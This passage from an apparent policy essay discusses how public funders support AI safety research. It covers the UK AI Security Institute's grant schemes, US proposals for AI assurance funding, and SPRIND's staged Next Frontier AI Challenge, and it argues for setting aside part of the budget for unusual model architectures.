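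OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the grant does not influence how the scheme selects projects, although the guidance allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. Company money lets the public funder support more projects, but a funder that wants to check companies' claims should probably not rely on those companies for a large part of its budget.

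The institute had planned to open another round of the scheme in summer 2026, but now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. That is a problem for a strategy of trying many things, because the funder learns the most after the first results come in. In one calculation by Scherer, each project has a 5% chance of solving a problem, and the funder wants a 95% chance that at least one succeeds within six periods. The cheapest plan starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, because an early success makes the later ones unnecessary. If no project succeeds before the last period, the plan funds 60 in total, about as many as the Alignment Project funded at once.

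The comparison is loose, because the Alignment Project's grantees work on many different problems and a funder that expects danger soon should start more projects early. But without a later round, the most promising projects will have to look elsewhere for money to grow. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the British government said it would invest an extra £120 million in the institute, but does not say how much will go to grants.

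The institute also runs a smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* asks applicants to propose research that would not otherwise occur. This tests additionality directly, though applicants have an obvious incentive to claim that their research meets the condition.

### Proposals in the United States

American organisations have proposed many ways to fund research on AI reliability, usually under the name "assurance". *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to pass a Reliable AI Research Act and build on AI Forge, a new DARPA programme. It argues that only the federal government can fund this research with enough scale, consistency and diversity. These aims compete when the budget is limited, because money spent on a few large, steady programmes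 to provide consistency is not available for the many different projects that provide diversity.

Kraprayoon proposes that the National Science Foundation recruit researchers for fixed terms to run fast grants, at a cost of about $40 million a year including the grants. This could reduce lock-in, because managers who stay only a few years have less reason to defend an old choice, but they are also less likely to know why the agency made it.

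In 2026 IFP recommended DARPA and National Science Foundation programmes on verification technology, which would let outsiders check how companies and countries use AI hardware. It also recommended hardware testbeds shared by government, industry and non-profits. This research is tied more closely to chips than to any type of network. IFP chose its recommendations partly by asking whether they would still be cheap or useful if the dangers it describes turned out to be unlikely. A safety funder could apply a similar test to architecture, preferring projects that would still be worth having if it guessed wrong about the next design.

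These are all proposals, so they provide no evidence that the conditions work.

### SPRIND's search for the next design

Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, is paying teams to replace today's designs. Its Next Frontier AI Challenge is an industrial programme meant to produce three competitive European AI companies, and its published terms do not mention safety research. Still, it shows how a public funder can combine parallel projects with staged money on a large scale. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI* describes three stages over 24 months, with a jury review after each:

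| Stage | Most teams | Most money per team | Most money in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| 2 | 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| 3 | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

Total funding is about €125 million. A team that reaches the end can receive €26.5 million, and SPRIND takes no equity in return. SPRIND holds back about three-quarters of the money until after the first review, the same proportion as in the hypothetical £60 million programme. The early grants of €3 million are each enough to pay for a real team, which partly answers the critical-mass objection.

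According to SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026), applicants had to promise at least a tenfold improvement in an important measure, such as energy use or how much data a model needs. The ten winners started in July. Some work on world models for robots, others on systems that keep learning from every interaction, and one trains models on the parameters of other neural networks. Incremental improvements to existing architectures do not qualify. According to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition to build Europe’s first frontier AI*, SPRIND reasons that European teams would lose on cost and speed if they copied the current leaders.

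A tournament like this mainly ranks the teams against each other, and all ten could be wrong about what comes after the transformer. The limits on team numbers are maximums, so the jury could advance fewer, but that would not be easy for an agency that has promised three European champions. SPRIND also wants a plan for reaching the market, which may count against a design whose main advantage is that people can understand it.

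The challenge could nevertheless be useful to a safety funder because it brings together several possible successors to today's models two years before any of them is likely to matter. A funder could pay for a few safety researchers to work beside each of the six second-stage teams, at €500,000 per team or €3 million in total. The researchers could find out early which probes, tests and monitors still work, and if they found something dangerous, the teams could still change their designs easily.

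### The case against too much caution

Conditions meant to protect a programme can also exclude the most original proposals. If a funder requires tests on two established model families, an applicant whose method only makes sense on a new design can't qualify. A rule that stops projects on architectures leading companies don't use would end most work on alternatives within a year. In 2004, CIFAR's neural networks would often have failed a requirement to match the best methods of the time.

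Rankings of competing methods can change, as they did in the wartime search for a way to produce material for an atomic bomb. Scherer describes five methods that the United States supported at first, each expected to cost about $100 million. In December 1941 officials considered centrifuges one of the two best. The method proved intractable, and they cancelled its production plant less than a year later. Centrifuges later became the preferred method of poorer countries. The cancellation was probably right for a government that needed a bomb quickly, but concluding that the idea was bad would have been a mistake.

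OpenAI similarly argues that progress on alignment may depend on breakthroughs that change the problem, so somebody should fund research that would "matter even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". It calls this research uncorrelated, meaning that it would not fail for the same reasons as other work. A large company has less reason to do such research itself because most of its models already share one approach.

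Research on unusual designs can be a good bet even when most of those designs fail. Suppose a £2 million project studies the safety of a design that has a 5% chance of becoming dominant, and the early knowledge would be worth £100 million if it did. The project's expected value is £5 million. Another £2 million project studies today's leading design and has an 80% chance of producing results worth £3 million, so its expected value is £2.4 million. A funder that judges its managers by how many projects succeed will push them towards the second project, even though the first has about twice the expected value.

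The 5% estimate is the weak point, because the unusual project loses money if the true figure is below 2%, and nobody can reliably tell 5% from 1% in advance. The inventors of a new design know the most about it but are the least likely to give a low number. A funder could also wait until a design becomes popular before studying it, which avoids paying for the nineteen that fail. Waiting works if researchers can adapt their methods in a few weeks, as with most probes, but it works badly if they need new theory, because by then companies may already be selling the product.

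A reasonable compromise is to set aside a fixed part of the budget, perhaps 10–20%, for designs that few people use. These projects would not have to work on current models, but they would start small, and funders would review them before making any large payment. Reviewers would check whether the team had learned something that made its design more or less promising. With the rest of the budget, funders could keep testing methods on several kinds of model to judge whether they will still work on whatever most people use next.
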